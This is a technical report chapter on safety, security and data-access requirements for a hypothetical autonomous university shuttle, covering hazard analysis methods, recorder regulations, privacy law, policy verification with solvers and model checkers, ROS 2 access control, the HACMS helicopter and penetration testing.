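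The first two rows show the conflict over the stop button. A security engineer who considered only the prankster would require a check before the button works, which would add a new cause to the first row. Analysts who consider both rows are more likely to leave the button alone and restrict the restart, or to let the shuttle roll clear of the road.

*Data-Flow-Based Extension* reports the use of STPA-Sec and its extensions on small reconnaissance drones and autonomous mining systems, and *UniSTPA* (2025) reports their use on the battery management of hybrid vehicles. The method's main weakness follows from its starting point. *Data-Flow-Based Extension* reports the criticism that STPA-Sec identifies only security goals that bear on safety and gives analysts little guidance on security concepts. For example, an analysis of braking and steering would never produce R5, because an employee who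 watches the cabin video out of curiosity doesn't make the shuttle do anything unsafe.

### Southampton's model of a mission at sea

A table like the one above relies on people to notice when two rows conflict. Researchers at the University of Southampton and the defence company Thales have tried to detect such conflicts with software. *Developing a Framework for Trustworthy Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Dghaym, Turnock and colleagues, 2019) models a mission in which an unmanned boat launches and recovers a small underwater vehicle in a shipping channel while keeping in contact with a drone.

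They used Event-B, a formal method in which a model consists of variables, events that change them, and *invariants*, statements that must stay true after every event. An event can have a *guard*, a condition that must hold before the event may happen. For each event, the software generates a statement to prove that says the event preserves every invariant.

One of their requirements was that a mission must meet a minimum criterion before it starts. As an invariant it reads:

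`missionStart = TRUE ⇒ requiresMin[missionTasks] ⊆ capabilities[assign∼[missionTasks]]`

The symbol ⇒ means "if … then", and ⊆ means "is contained in". If the mission has started, the vehicles assigned to its tasks must have the capabilities those tasks require. The model also had an event that removes a capability from a vehicle. Without a guard, this event could break the invariant during a mission, so the proof fails. Adding a guard that prevents removal while the vehicle has a task fixes this.

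The exercise also revealed that the written requirements didn't specify whether a vehicle may leave its task before the mission ends. If it may, the condition can't be an invariant and must instead be a guard on the start of the mission. Dghaym and colleagues point out that conflicting invariants would also make the model impossible to prove, which would alert the modeller.

For the shuttle, an invariant might be that whenever the doors are open, the attendant opened them. Adding an event in which a firefighter pulls the outside handle would make the proof fail. The modeller would then have to delete the handle or write the exception into the invariant, and the university would learn about the conflict before the doors were built. But the software can detect the conflict only if the model includes the firefighter. A proof can also fail without such a conflict, as with the missing guard in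 the Southampton example.

The 2019 model contained no security requirements or time limits. Dghaym and colleagues left both to later work, along with their larger aim of defining *safety and security envelopes*, the limits within which the system's responses must stay. They describe "policing functions" that would monitor an AI system's decisions and trigger a failsafe action when one falls outside the envelope, such as making a drone loiter or a vessel surface. Like stopping a shuttle, surfacing is not always safe, because in a shipping channel there may be a ship overhead.

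The group's follow-up, *An STPA-based Formal Composition Framework for Trustworthy Autonomous Maritime Systems* by Dghaym, Hoang and colleagues, added security to the method. It combined a form of STPA with formal modelling to generate both safety and security requirements for the same kind of mission. They built the model from smaller parts to deal with some of the difficulties of formal modelling.

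### One analysis or two?

In *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, Putzer and Wozniak (2020) favour a single analysis of safety, security, privacy, usability and several other qualities, which they treat as aspects of trustworthiness. They take every aspect through the same steps, from hazards and risks to countermeasures. They do this because the aspects can support or exclude each other, so someone has to weigh them together. The four conflicts on the shuttle support this view.

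Putzer and Wozniak also warn that combining the aspects takes care, particularly when it mixes uncertainty due to chance with uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. If a combined analysis rates brake failures and intrusions on one scale from 1 to 10, a 6 based on good measurements looks the same as a 6 that is a guess.

Supporters of two coordinated analyses can also point to R5, which accident-centred methods tend to miss. The two analyses go out of date at different speeds, too. Fitting a new brake requires a new hazard analysis, but a newly published attack can invalidate the threat analysis even if the shuttle hasn't changed.

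Published comparisons don't settle this dispute. A study by Wei, summarised in *An STPA-based Approach*, compared STPA-Sec with CHASSIS, another joint method, on autonomous vehicles. STPA-Sec was stronger on how people, organisations and technology interact, while CHASSIS focused more on flows of information and on what misusers and attackers might do. A second study, listed in the references of *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), compares an extension of STPA with a method called UFoI-E. Both studies compare one joint method with another, so neither tests whether a joint analysis finds more conflicts than two separate ones.

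Two analyses with a shared list of control actions are probably the better choice for a small buyer such as the university, because a safety assessor and a security tester are easier to hire than one person who is good at both. The assessor and the tester must meet before either analysis is final. The safety assessor should go through each command that a security rule would refuse and ask who might need to give it in a fire. The security tester should ask what a bored student could do with any command that a safety rule leaves open to anyone.

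## Who may read, copy or alter the system's data?

R5 restricts the cabin video to named purposes, but the university still has to name them. The university also needs rules for the shuttle's other data, which differ in whose information they expose and how long anyone needs them.

| Kind of data | Principal | Purpose | Permitted operation | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live telemetry and outside video | On-shift remote operator | Advising or driving the shuttle | View | The desk stores nothing |
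| Cabin recordings | Investigator appointed by the university | A reported incident | View; copy the relevant minutes | 7 days |
| Location history | Fleet manager | Planning the timetable | Read | 30 days, then hourly totals |
| Crash and takeover records | Investigator, or an authority with a legal claim | Finding the cause | Read and copy | 3 years |
| Maintenance data | Technician or outside repairer | A named repair | Read; add a repair note | Life of the shuttle |
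| Training and update data | Manufacturer | Improving the driving software | Copy after masking faces and number plates | 2 years |

The invented university chose these retention periods. A passenger who hurts a hand in the door on Friday evening may not complain until Monday, so 48 hours would be too short for cabin recordings. A month of recordings would document the habits of everyone who commutes by shuttle. Seven days is a compromise, and it works only if a complaint stops the deletion of the relevant minutes. Someone other than the attendant or operator on duty should decide when to stop the deletion. The three-year period for crash records should match the local deadline for injury claims.

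The table separates viewing from copying because the university can end a person's right to view data but can't recall a copy. An operator who is only allowed to view data can still photograph the screen. The manufacturer's copies are the hardest to take back. It can delete the recordings after two years, but vehicles will still be running the driving software it trained on them.

### Reading and writing need separate rules

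A maintenance contract that grants "full access to diagnostic data" lets the technician both read and change the data, and these carry different risks.

Reading the system's data can reveal private information about people and how to command the shuttle. If the diagnostic log contains complete command messages, a reader may be able to replay one. If it contains the hand controller's secret key, the reader can take over the shuttle. The university should therefore require that no log contain a key, a password or a command that the shuttle would still accept.

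Anyone who can alter the data can change what the shuttle does or what people later believe it did. Someone who moves a stop line on the stored map by three metres could make the shuttle wait on a pedestrian crossing. Someone who falsifies the recorded software version could make staff believe that the shuttle has the fix for forged steering commands, and they would then switch remote driving back on. An operator who hit a bollard could edit the takeover record to name the attendant instead.

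Permission to read data doesn't imply permission to write it, or vice versa. The speed sensor has to write readings but never needs to read the history, while an investigator has to read records that nobody should change. Computer scientists have had separate models for secrecy and integrity since the 1970s. The Bell–LaPadula model protects secrecy, so it lets a low-ranking program write to a high-ranking file that it can't read. The Biba model protects integrity, so it prohibits this, because the program could corrupt the file. For example, a passenger's phone app that ranked below the takeover record could add entries to it under Bell–LaPadula but not under Biba.

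Under R6, no operating role may alter the record, and deleting it counts as altering it. The record should therefore be deleted only automatically, when the retention period ends, and no operating role should be able to shorten that period.

### What the recorders store

An *event data recorder* stores measurements such as speed and braking for a short time around a crash. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), which sets international rules for these recorders in cars, excludes the vehicle's identification number and location from the data. It leaves the tools for extracting the data to national rules and doesn't override privacy law. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to adapt the rules to vehicles that either a driver or an automated system can operate. Its exclusions include information about any user and the date and time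 of the event.

Such a recorder might show that the shuttle hit a bollard at 14 km/h without braking. It wouldn't show who was driving or the date of the crash, so nobody could check the shift roster to see who was on duty.

A second device, the *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD), fills part of this gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, it stores time-stamped events, such as the activation or deactivation of an automated feature, departures from the operational design domain and fallback responses. It also stores continuous vehicle motion and sensor data around a trigger such as a collision.

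| Question after a collision | Event data recorder | DSSAD | Takeover record (R6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast was the shuttle going? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Was the driving software in control? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which person was in control? | No | Not necessarily | Yes |

Suppose the remote operator takes over at 14:07:48 and the shuttle hits a bollard at 14:08:05. The DSSAD shows that the driving software had been off for 17 seconds. In a private car, that would suggest the person in the driver's seat was driving, but on the shuttle either the attendant or the remote operator could have been. The takeover record therefore has to include the identity that the enforcement point verified.

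The clocks also have to agree. If the remote desk keeps its own log and its clock is 20 seconds fast, that log will wrongly show the operator taking over at 14:08:08, after the crash. The shuttle should therefore stamp every entry with its own clock and number the entries in order.

The reason for a change of control matters too. UN Regulation No. 157 requires lane-keeping systems to have a recorder that logs whether the driver switched the system off or overrode it by steering, braking or accelerating. A similar entry for the shuttle would help distinguish a deliberate takeover from an accidental knock on the hand controller.

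TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* treats recorded transitions as evidence of who had control and who may be liable. It also calls for recorders that keep data for a defined period, let authorised parties retrieve it in a standard format, and prevent tampering. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Review of the existing national / regional activities and a proposed way*, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that the data's main purposes were to monitor safety and to identify when the automated system was in control. Others could use the data to settle liability, but that was not the main goal.

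The shuttle's record should also include requests for advice and the answers. Advice doesn't change who holds control, but a wrong answer can be dangerous, as it was with Waymo's car in Austin.

### The recorder rules of June 2026

UN News (2026) reports that the UN regulations on automated driving require vehicles to have a DSSAD and to make safety-relevant data available for oversight. The detailed provisions are in Annex 6 of the global technical regulation and Annex 8 of Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*.

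Drafts from spring 2026 made images mandatory. An April proposal for Regulation No. 185, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, set the recording window to run from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. A 15 May proposal for the global regulation set the same window (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139*, 2026). The working party then adopted later revisions of the May proposals. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) confirms that the final June version of Regulation No. 185 included changes to data recording, but it gives no figures. A buyer should check the window in Annex 8 before copying it into a contract.

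Seven seconds of images is enough to show what was in front of the shuttle, which travels about 39 metres in that time at 20 km/h, but it may not show the change of control. In the bollard example, the images would begin ten seconds after the operator took over, so investigators would have to rely on the time-stamped events for the takeover.

The recorder also has to detect that an event has occurred. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a May 2026 paper, the vehicle makers' association OICA and the parts suppliers' association CLEPA criticised the triggers for heavy vehicles. They said sudden deceleration was too sensitive a trigger for storing data over several months, and that two others, "last stop" and "safety systems", were unreliable signs of a crash. They wanted to combine collision detection with a signal from the restraint system, which includes the airbags, or with a new independent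 trigger.

If these triggers apply to a larger shuttle, every hard stop for a cyclist might create a recording. In a small memory, these false alarms could overwrite the recording of a real crash. A bump at walking pace might not create a recording, so the attendant should have a button that saves the last few seconds.

A fire could destroy the record, so the university could send a copy of each takeover entry to a second store as soon as the shuttle records it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026), the UN group on recorders had not settled the question of fire-resistant storage by February 2026. It had also postponed a decision on event data recorders for automated driving systems because they overlap with the DSSAD.

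The rules on who may extract the data are less settled. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would make DSSAD data retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data are on the vehicle or elsewhere. Vehicles with manual controls would also display when the automated feature was activated or deactivated, but access to the exact times would be restricted for data protection.

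A public standard lets police or a repairer read the recorder without buying the manufacturer's tool. It doesn't give them permission, so the shuttle must still check who is asking. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the recorder group planned in May 2026 to submit guidance in July on what "readily accessible" means.

The shuttle's location determines which of these rules bind it. According to the United Nations notice, countries that don't object to Regulation No. 185 may still formally declare that they won't apply it from its starting date. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that a country that finds it can't write the global regulation into its own law is expected to give written reasons. The EU has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*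 (2022), whose consolidated text is dated 24 March 2026.

### Who has a legal claim to the data

The EU Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, has applied since September 2025. It gives the user of a connected product a right to the data the product generates, if the manufacturer or another data holder can readily obtain it. The user is whoever owns the product, has a contractual right to use it temporarily, or receives a related digital service. The university is therefore a user of its shuttle, but a passenger who only rides in it usually isn't.

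The university can also ask the data holder to send the data to a third party, such as an independent repairer. The repairer may use the data only for the agreed purpose, and not to develop a competing product. The Act allows the user and the data holder to agree on restrictions if access could undermine the product's legally required security and seriously endanger people. This could justify withholding a log that reveals how to send steering commands, but withholding a list of worn door parts would be hard to justify on these grounds.

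People in the recordings have rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A passenger can ask for a copy of their personal data, and the university normally has a month to respond. The copy must not harm the rights of others, so the university may have to mask other passengers' faces. The GDPR also requires a legal basis for using personal data, limits their use to stated purposes, and prohibits keeping them in identifiable form for longer than necessary. The attendant, whose work is documented in the takeover record, has these rights too.

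The Data Act doesn't override the GDPR. If the university asks for personal data about someone else, it needs a legal basis to receive that data. The Commission proposed amendments to both laws in November 2025, so a contract should refer to the consolidated texts in force when the parties sign it.

In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an event data recorder the property of the vehicle's owner, or of the lessee if the vehicle is leased. Others may retrieve the data with that person's consent, under a court or administrative order, for an authorised federal safety investigation, for emergency medical care, or for traffic safety research. Investigators and researchers must not disclose the owner's or lessee's identity or the vehicle identification number.

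This Act uses a federal definition of event data that excludes audio and video, so it doesn't determine who owns the cabin recordings. It protects the vehicle's owner or lessee. If the university owns the shuttle, the Act gives a passenger no say over the crash data.

Investigators' powers differ by country and agency, so the university should require staff to check the legal basis of each request and record what they hand over. A police officer may move the shuttle in an emergency, but that doesn't give the officer a right to last week's cabin video.

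### A repairer asks for the door logs

Suppose the shuttle's doors sometimes reopen for no obvious reason. The university hires an independent repairer, who asks for 30 days of cabin video and door logs with exact times. The Data Act gives the university a right to share the shuttle's data. But the doors stay open longer for a passenger with a walking frame, so even without the video, the logs would reveal her weekly visits to the campus clinic.

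Refusing the request would leave a faulty door in service, which could injure the same passenger. The repairer needs only the fault codes, motor current, obstruction readings, temperature and software version, but granting the request in full would also reveal the passengers' names and the stops where they got on.

Replacing each date with a running count of door openings isn't enough to hide when and where a fault happened. If the doors open about 200 times a day, a fault at opening 1,210 happened around the tenth opening of the seventh day, and anyone with the timetable could estimate the time and the stop. The university could instead give only the week of each fault and list that week's faults in random order. The repairer could still see whether the fault is getting worse.

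The resulting rule might be:

> For a named door repair, the contracted repairer may read the fault codes, motor current, obstruction readings, temperature and software version for each door fault in the past 30 days. The shuttle gives the week of each fault but not the time or the stop. If these data don't explain the fault, the university's investigator may show the repairer up to ten seconds of available cabin video around a fault, with faces masked. The repairer may not copy the video or change the log. Access ends when the repair is complete or after 14 days, and the repairer then deletes the data.

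The rule also makes the repair harder. If the fault occurs only after three quick openings in a row, the random order hides the pattern. The repairer could then ask for the missing detail and explain why it matters. The university keeps cabin video for only seven days, so the relevant clip may also be gone. But keeping every passenger's video longer because of an occasional door fault would be hard to justify.

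### What anonymised data still reveal

Location data can identify a traveller by the pattern of trips even after names are removed. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) analysed 15 months of mobile phone data on 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. A shuttle that serves a small campus has fewer passengers, so each is easier to single out.

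Suppose the university publishes the number of people who get off at the clinic each hour, rounded to the nearest five. A count of two is published as 0 and a count of three as 5. A neighbour who knows that two people got off there between nine and ten can infer from a published 5 that at least one more did. This does not break R5, because nobody opened a cabin recording.

An information-flow requirement applies to the published table itself and compares what outsiders would see with and without one passenger's trips. Its strictest form requires the two tables to be identical. But if removing any one passenger never changes the table, the university could remove every passenger, one by one, and still get the same table. Outsiders could then learn nothing from it about how many people use the shuttle.

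*Differential privacy* is a weaker requirement that allows a limited difference. The publishing program, M, adds random noise to the counts. For any two sets of trips, D and D′, that differ only in one passenger's trips, and any set S of possible tables, it must satisfy:

`P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)`

P means probability, and the university chooses ε, which limits the leak. If e^ε is 2, no table can be more than twice as likely with the passenger's trips as without them. Repeated publication weakens the protection because the factors multiply, so after ten weekly tables the limit is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

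The noise may make detailed tables useless. If the university counts at most ten trips per passenger each week, the standard method for e^ε = 2 changes each hourly count by about 14 on average. That would obscure the hourly figures for an eight-seat shuttle but hardly affect a weekly total of 2,000 trips. The university could publish the weekly total and let only the fleet manager see the hourly counts.

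## How are the requirements verified before the system is put into use?

The university's rules for commands, takeovers and data so far exist only on paper. Before the shuttle carries passengers, somebody has to check that the rules don't permit anything the university meant to forbid, and that the shuttle follows them.

*Policy analysis* checks the written rules for requests that they wrongly permit or refuse. *Model checking* explores every reachable state of a model, which is a simplified description of the system. Both methods check only a description of the shuttle, so engineers also test the shuttle itself. They try commands, break parts of it on purpose (*fault injection*) and pay people to attack it (*penetration testing*).

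| Requirement | Method | What a positive result shows | What else it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: one holder at most | Model checking of the takeover rules | No reachable state of the model has two holders | The code follows the model |
| R2: only the holder's commands | Model checking, plus a proof that messages are authentic | The model executes only the holder's commands, and an attacker can't forge or replay them | The code follows both models |
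| R3: who may take over | Policy analysis | The rules give nobody else a takeover in service | The shuttle applies the rules as written |
| R4: passenger stop | Timed tests with fault injection | The shuttle stopped in time in the tests | Other conditions are no worse than the tested ones |
| R5: cabin video | Policy analysis for access; paired runs for leaks | The rules refuse other purposes, and the pairs revealed no leak | Untested pairs would behave like the tested ones |
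| R6: the record | Attempts to alter or bypass it from every role | No attempt succeeded | The testers tried every route to the record |

The results also depend on the assumptions listed for each requirement, such as secret keys and a correct clock. The analysis for R3 can cover every case that the rules distinguish, while a tester checking R4 can press the button only a limited number of times.

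### A technician takes over a moving shuttle

Suppose the university's policy has four rules for takeovers, and a request succeeds if at least one of them permits it:

- P1. The attendant may take over at any time.
- P2. In normal service, an on-shift remote operator may take over at a standstill.
- P3. In the workshop, the maintenance technician may take over at a standstill.
- P4. In an emergency, an on-shift remote operator or maintenance technician may take over.

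The university wrote rule P4 so that a technician could drive a stopped shuttle away from a fire. It forgot to include the word "stopped", so the rule also lets a technician take control of a moving shuttle.

Each case combines one of 7 roles, one of 4 modes (normal service, degraded, emergency and workshop), whether the shuttle is moving, and whether the person is on shift, which gives 7 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 112 cases. The rules permit 23 of them, and exactly one of those is the mistake. Someone who tried ten cases at random would have about a one-in-eleven chance of finding it.

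A *solver* is a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Let A, O and T mean that the person is the attendant, remote operator or technician. N, E and W stand for normal service, emergency and workshop, M for moving and S for on shift. The four rules become:

`permit = A ∨ (O ∧ S ∧ N ∧ ¬M) ∨ (T ∧ W ∧ ¬M) ∨ ((O ∨ T) ∧ S ∧ E)`

The forbidden situation is `T ∧ M`, and the solver looks for values that make both formulas true. Since each person has one role, making T true makes A and O false, which rules out P1 and P2. Making M true rules out P3. P4 reduces to `S ∧ E`, and both can be true. The solver therefore returns a case with an on-shift technician, an emergency and a moving shuttle.

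If "in service" means normal service, checking R3 alone would have missed this mistake, which occurs only in an emergency. The university had to think of the forbidden situation before the solver could search for it.

After the university adds "at a standstill" for the technician, the solver finds no values that fit. This proves that these rules never give a technician control of a moving shuttle. But a policy that refuses every request would pass the same check, so the university should also have the solver compare the old and new rules and list a request on which they differ. If an engineer had added "at a standstill" to the whole of P4, the comparison could reveal that a remote operator can no longer take over a moving shuttle in an emergency.

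### Why real policies need a solver

A short program can check 112 cases one by one. Twenty more yes-or-no conditions would raise that to 117 million, and if the rules also mention speeds, times and membership of groups, listing every case becomes impossible. A solver can rule out cases without listing them. For example, it can deduce that no speed is both zero and above zero without trying each speed.

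Amazon built a tool of this kind, Zelkova, to find mistakes in the permissions of its cloud service. It later developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing the permissions of any application. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the analysis on a to-do list application. One rule prohibits interns from creating lists. Someone rewrites the rules and expects them to mean the same, but the solver finds an intern who could previously see his own lists and now can't. Across three example applications, such checks took 75 milliseconds on average.

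The main achievement is reliability rather than speed, since these were small examples. Earlier tools could miss a counterexample, report an impossible one, or run without ever finishing. For instance, a solver might report a counterexample in which two teams belong to each other, which Cedar doesn't allow. Stating the ban on circular membership for all possible teams would make some questions unanswerable. Cutler and colleagues state it only for the teams that the rules under analysis refer to. This is enough because they gave up some expressive power for reliable answers, leaving general loops and open-ended searches out of Cedar.

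According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), if a rule causes an error during evaluation, Cedar ignores that rule and decides without it. Suppose the university leaves P4 as it was and adds a separate rule that forbids technicians from taking over when the speed is above zero. If the speed reading is missing, the new rule causes an error and Cedar ignores it, so P4 lets the technician take over even if the vehicle is moving. Cedar's validator warns about rules that use a value without checking that it exists. Putting the speed condition in P4 itself is safer still, because if the reading is missing, P4 causes the error and grants nothing.

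A solver also can't check whether the formula means what the university intended. In *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes Cedar rules and a solver checks them against approved statements of what the rules must allow and may allow. The system finished 197 policies in 200 test cases, but only 178 permitted exactly the same requests as the reference policy. The other 19 differed even though they had passed the checks. In one of the paper's examples, band members may download their band's album, but a careless definition of "band member" would admit members of any band, and no later check can detect this error. "On shift" could go wrong in the same way if the university runs a second shuttle elsewhere and the rules don't specify which shuttle the operator is on shift for.

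### Generating tests from the rules

In *Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models*, written for NIST, Hu, Kuhn and Yaga (2017) consider misconfigured policies a more common cause of breaches than cryptographic failures. They review ways to check a policy and then test the software that applies it. Hu, Kuhn and Xie (2008) had earlier proposed writing the policy in the language of a model checker and generating the test cases from it. NIST's *Access Control Policy Tool*, a prototype begun in 2009, combines model checking and test generation with a program for *combinatorial testing*.

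Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every pair or triple of values instead of every complete combination. For the shuttle's takeovers, 28 tests can cover every pair, but the technician and the emergency then appear together in only one test, and the shuttle may be standing still in it. Even 56 tests that cover every triple could miss the mistake in P4, which shows up only when all four values occur together. Covering every group of four takes all 112 tests.

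The university can run the 112 attempts on a closed track in less than six hours, at three minutes each. The attempts repeat the solver's work on the rules, but they also test the shuttle's code, which the solver did not check.

*Coverage* is the share of items, such as rules or lines of code, that the tests have exercised. High coverage can be misleading. A test in which a remote operator takes over in an emergency exercises P4, so a tester could report that every rule has been tried without noticing the mistake. *Mutation testing* is a stricter check on the tests. The tester plants errors in copies of the policy, for example by deleting "at a standstill" from P3, and counts how many the tests detect.

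### Two clients and the JAUS rules

Policy analysis covers one request at a time, but a takeover depends on earlier events, which model checking can take into account. The model has two clients, the operator and the attendant, who follow the JAUS rules. As before, the default authority code is 50, the operator's is 100 and the attendant's is 150. If we ignore the timer's exact value, the model has three states: nobody has control, the operator has it, or the attendant has it. From each state, the checker tries every request, release and timeout.

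Some properties hold in this model:

- At most one client has control. This is true by construction, because the service stores one address.
- `G(attendant_requests → X(holder = attendant))`. Whenever the attendant requests control, the attendant has it in the next state.
- `G(holder = attendant → X(holder ≠ operator))`. The operator never takes control directly from the attendant.

The requirements also don't guarantee that an operator who keeps asking for control eventually gets it. In the counterexample, an attendant renews control forever. The university wants the attendant to have priority, so it can accept this failure.

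Now let each client state any code from 0 to 255, as the message format allows. The model grows to 413 states, which is still tiny, and the attendant's priority disappears:

| Step | Event | Holder | Current code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Nobody | 50 |
| 1 | Operator requests control and states 255 | Operator | 255 |
| 2 | Attendant requests control and states 150 | Operator | 255 |

The attendant couldn't take control by stating 255 either, because a challenger's code must be higher than the holder's. As long as the operator's desk keeps renewing, nobody can take control from it.

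The earlier repair was to have the enforcement point work out each code from the sender's role. If the model replaces the stated code in every request with the correct one, it has three states again and both properties about the attendant hold again. But the table published by OpenJAUS also includes the message SetAuthority, which lets the holder change the current code if the new one is "valid". The modeller has to decide what "valid" means. If it includes every number up to 255, the operator can gain control with the correct code, 100, and then raise it to 255. The enforcement point must therefore check this message too.

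The university has learned something about the protocol from even this small model, but nothing about the shuttle's software. If a programmer wrote "at least" where the rule requires "above", two operators with equal codes could keep taking control from each other, and the model would still pass.

### Proving that a message is authentic

The model assumes that a request attributed to the attendant came from the attendant. This assumption requires a separate proof about the messages and cryptographic keys.

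Such proofs usually assume the attacker that Dolev and Yao described in 1983, who can read, block, alter, replay and invent messages but can't break the cryptography or guess a key. They must show that whenever the shuttle accepts a command as the attendant's, the attendant sent that command, and that the shuttle accepts it only once. Tools such as ProVerif and Tamarin search for an attack or prove that none exists in the model.

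If messages to the shuttle carried a signature but no counter, the tool would find that an attacker could replay them. A counter inside the signed message prevents this, because the shuttle rejects any message whose number it has already accepted.

People are bad at finding such attacks by reading a protocol. Needham and Schroeder published a protocol for proving identity in 1978, and Lowe found an attack on it only in 1995. He later showed that a model checker could find the attack too.

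For a vehicle, the requirement that each command be accepted only once also needs a time limit, such as half a second between sending and execution. Without one, an attacker could block a genuine "move forward" command and deliver it twenty seconds later, when a pedestrian is in front of the shuttle. The shuttle would accept it because it had not accepted that command before. With a time limit, the proof also depends on the clocks.

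### Access control in ROS 2

The next step is to check that the robot's software enforces the rules. Many robots use ROS, the Robot Operating System, in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages over named channels. The original version let any node use any channel. *SROS* (2016) describes an extension that stores each node's permissions in a signed certificate. Permissions are hard to write by hand without mistakes, so the extension can also generate them from a log of what the nodes do.

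ROS 2 sends its messages through a standard called DDS (Data Distribution Service), which has its own permission files. *Procedurally Provisioned Access Control for Robotic Systems* (White, Christensen and colleagues, 2018) presents tools that translate a readable policy into these files. The translation is easy to get wrong because a prohibition always overrides a permission in the policy language, while DDS applies the first rule that matches. If "allow all shuttle channels" comes before "deny steering", DDS never reaches the second rule, so the translator has to put the prohibitions first.

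They tested the result on a standard demonstration in which one node, the talker, sends messages to another, the listener:

1. They ran the two nodes without security and recorded which node used which channel.
2. They wrote the smallest policy that allowed exactly those uses.
3. They listed every possible action by each node on every channel or service, including all the actions that the policy forbade.
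4. They worked out from the policy which actions should succeed, then attempted all of them on the real software and compared the results.

The real software blocked some actions that the policy allowed and permitted others that it forbade. In Ardent, the release tested, nodes started some of their core services under an empty group name. The minimal policy didn't allow that name, so nodes couldn't start. The existing workaround allowed the name, but this let the talker reach services intended only for the listener.

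DDS also split each ROS channel name into two parts and checked them separately. On the shuttle, a program with permission for `/doors/command` and `/steering/status` could therefore also use `/steering/command`. The written policy would look reasonable, and a solver checking it would find nothing wrong.

White and colleagues also compared their minimal policy with the security tools' default template and found that the template contained unnecessary permissions left over from a workaround for an older version.

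The study covered two nodes, exact channel names and a release now long out of date, and its designers expected the next release to simplify the naming. The method remains more relevant than the particular faults. Its weak point is the first step, which treats whatever happened in the recorded run as legitimate. The policy would block the stop button if nobody pressed it during the recording.

*SROS2* (2022) describes later tools that make the work easier by issuing identities, encrypting all traffic by default, translating permissions into the DDS format and discovering the permissions that a running system needs. However, in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, Deng and colleagues (2022) modelled the security functions of ROS 2 and used a model checker to find four vulnerabilities, which they then exploited on test robots. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) cites a separate analysis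 of DDS and a public dispute over flaws that the company Alias Robotics claimed to have found in ROS 2. A university that buys a shuttle with ROS 2 should test every action again after each update.

### An unmanned helicopter under attack

In 2012, the US military research agency DARPA started HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme to build vehicles with mathematical proof that they resist intruders. They included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

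The engineers rebuilt the software of the helicopter's mission computer on seL4, a small operating-system core, or kernel, that keeps programs apart. Researchers had proved mathematically that seL4's code does what its specification requires and that, if engineers configure the kernel correctly, a program can't read or change another program's data without permission. Nobody proved that all the helicopter's software was correct, and the kernel proofs assume that the processor works as its makers describe.

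A professional attack team tested the helicopter in the summer of 2015. *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Hartnett, 2016) reports that the attackers had six weeks and began with access to one part of the computer system, but failed to get from there to the flight controls. It also reports that before the rebuild, taking over the helicopter would have been about as easy as breaking into a home Wi-Fi network.

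*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a flight in February 2017 with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but didn't affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

Giving the attackers a head start made this a much better test than asking them to break in from outside. A real intruder will eventually find a weak program, probably in the camera or the passenger display, and the test examined what happens after that. For the shuttle, the same design would keep the cabin screen's software separate from the steering, so an intruder who controls the screen couldn't send a driving command. It wouldn't stop an intruder who has the attendant's key, because those commands arrive by the permitted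 route.

HACMS is strong evidence that verified separation works on a real vehicle, but six weeks of failed attacks don't prove that no attack exists. The seL4 proofs are stronger evidence about the kernel than the failed attacks are, but the attacks also provide evidence about everything the proofs don't cover.

### Attacking and breaking the shuttle on purpose

For its own penetration test, the university should specify what the testers get and what counts as success. It could give them two weeks, the design documents, the login of an off-shift operator and a hand controller that the attendant has reported lost. The testers succeed if they read the cabin video without a permitted purpose, change the record or make the shuttle execute a driving command. Each of these goals corresponds to a requirement.

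Proof that messages are authentic does not protect against a thief using the lost hand controller, because the shuttle accepts the controller's messages as authentic until the university cancels its credentials. The testers should measure the time from the attendant's report to the moment when the shuttle starts rejecting the controller's messages. This can reveal delays in the cancellation process, such as a forty-minute wait because the person who can cancel the credentials is at lunch.

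Fault injection covers accidents, and attacks that look like accidents:

| Injected fault | What the tester checks |
|---|---|
| Cut the radio link during remote driving | The shuttle brakes within its time limit |
| Freeze the speed reading at zero while the shuttle is moving | The doors stay shut, and a passenger stop continues to a real standstill |
| Restart the vehicle computer during a takeover | Nobody has control afterwards until someone requests it |
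| Set the clock back by a day | Yesterday's operator is still off shift |
| Fill the storage for the record | The shuttle preserves old entries and still lets passengers stop it |

The university may not have decided what the shuttle should do in the last fault, when the record is full. R6 doesn't allow a takeover without an entry, but refusing the attendant could leave the shuttle stuck on the road. The shuttle should warn the fleet manager long before the record fills up and reserve some space for emergencies.

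The tester should check R4 while these faults are present, because a stop button that works in a quiet depot may respond too late when the computer is busy with a flood of radio messages. If 300 stops under such conditions all succeed, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one per cent, provided the stops are typical of those in service. This estimate does not cover attacks, because an attacker will look for untypical conditions.

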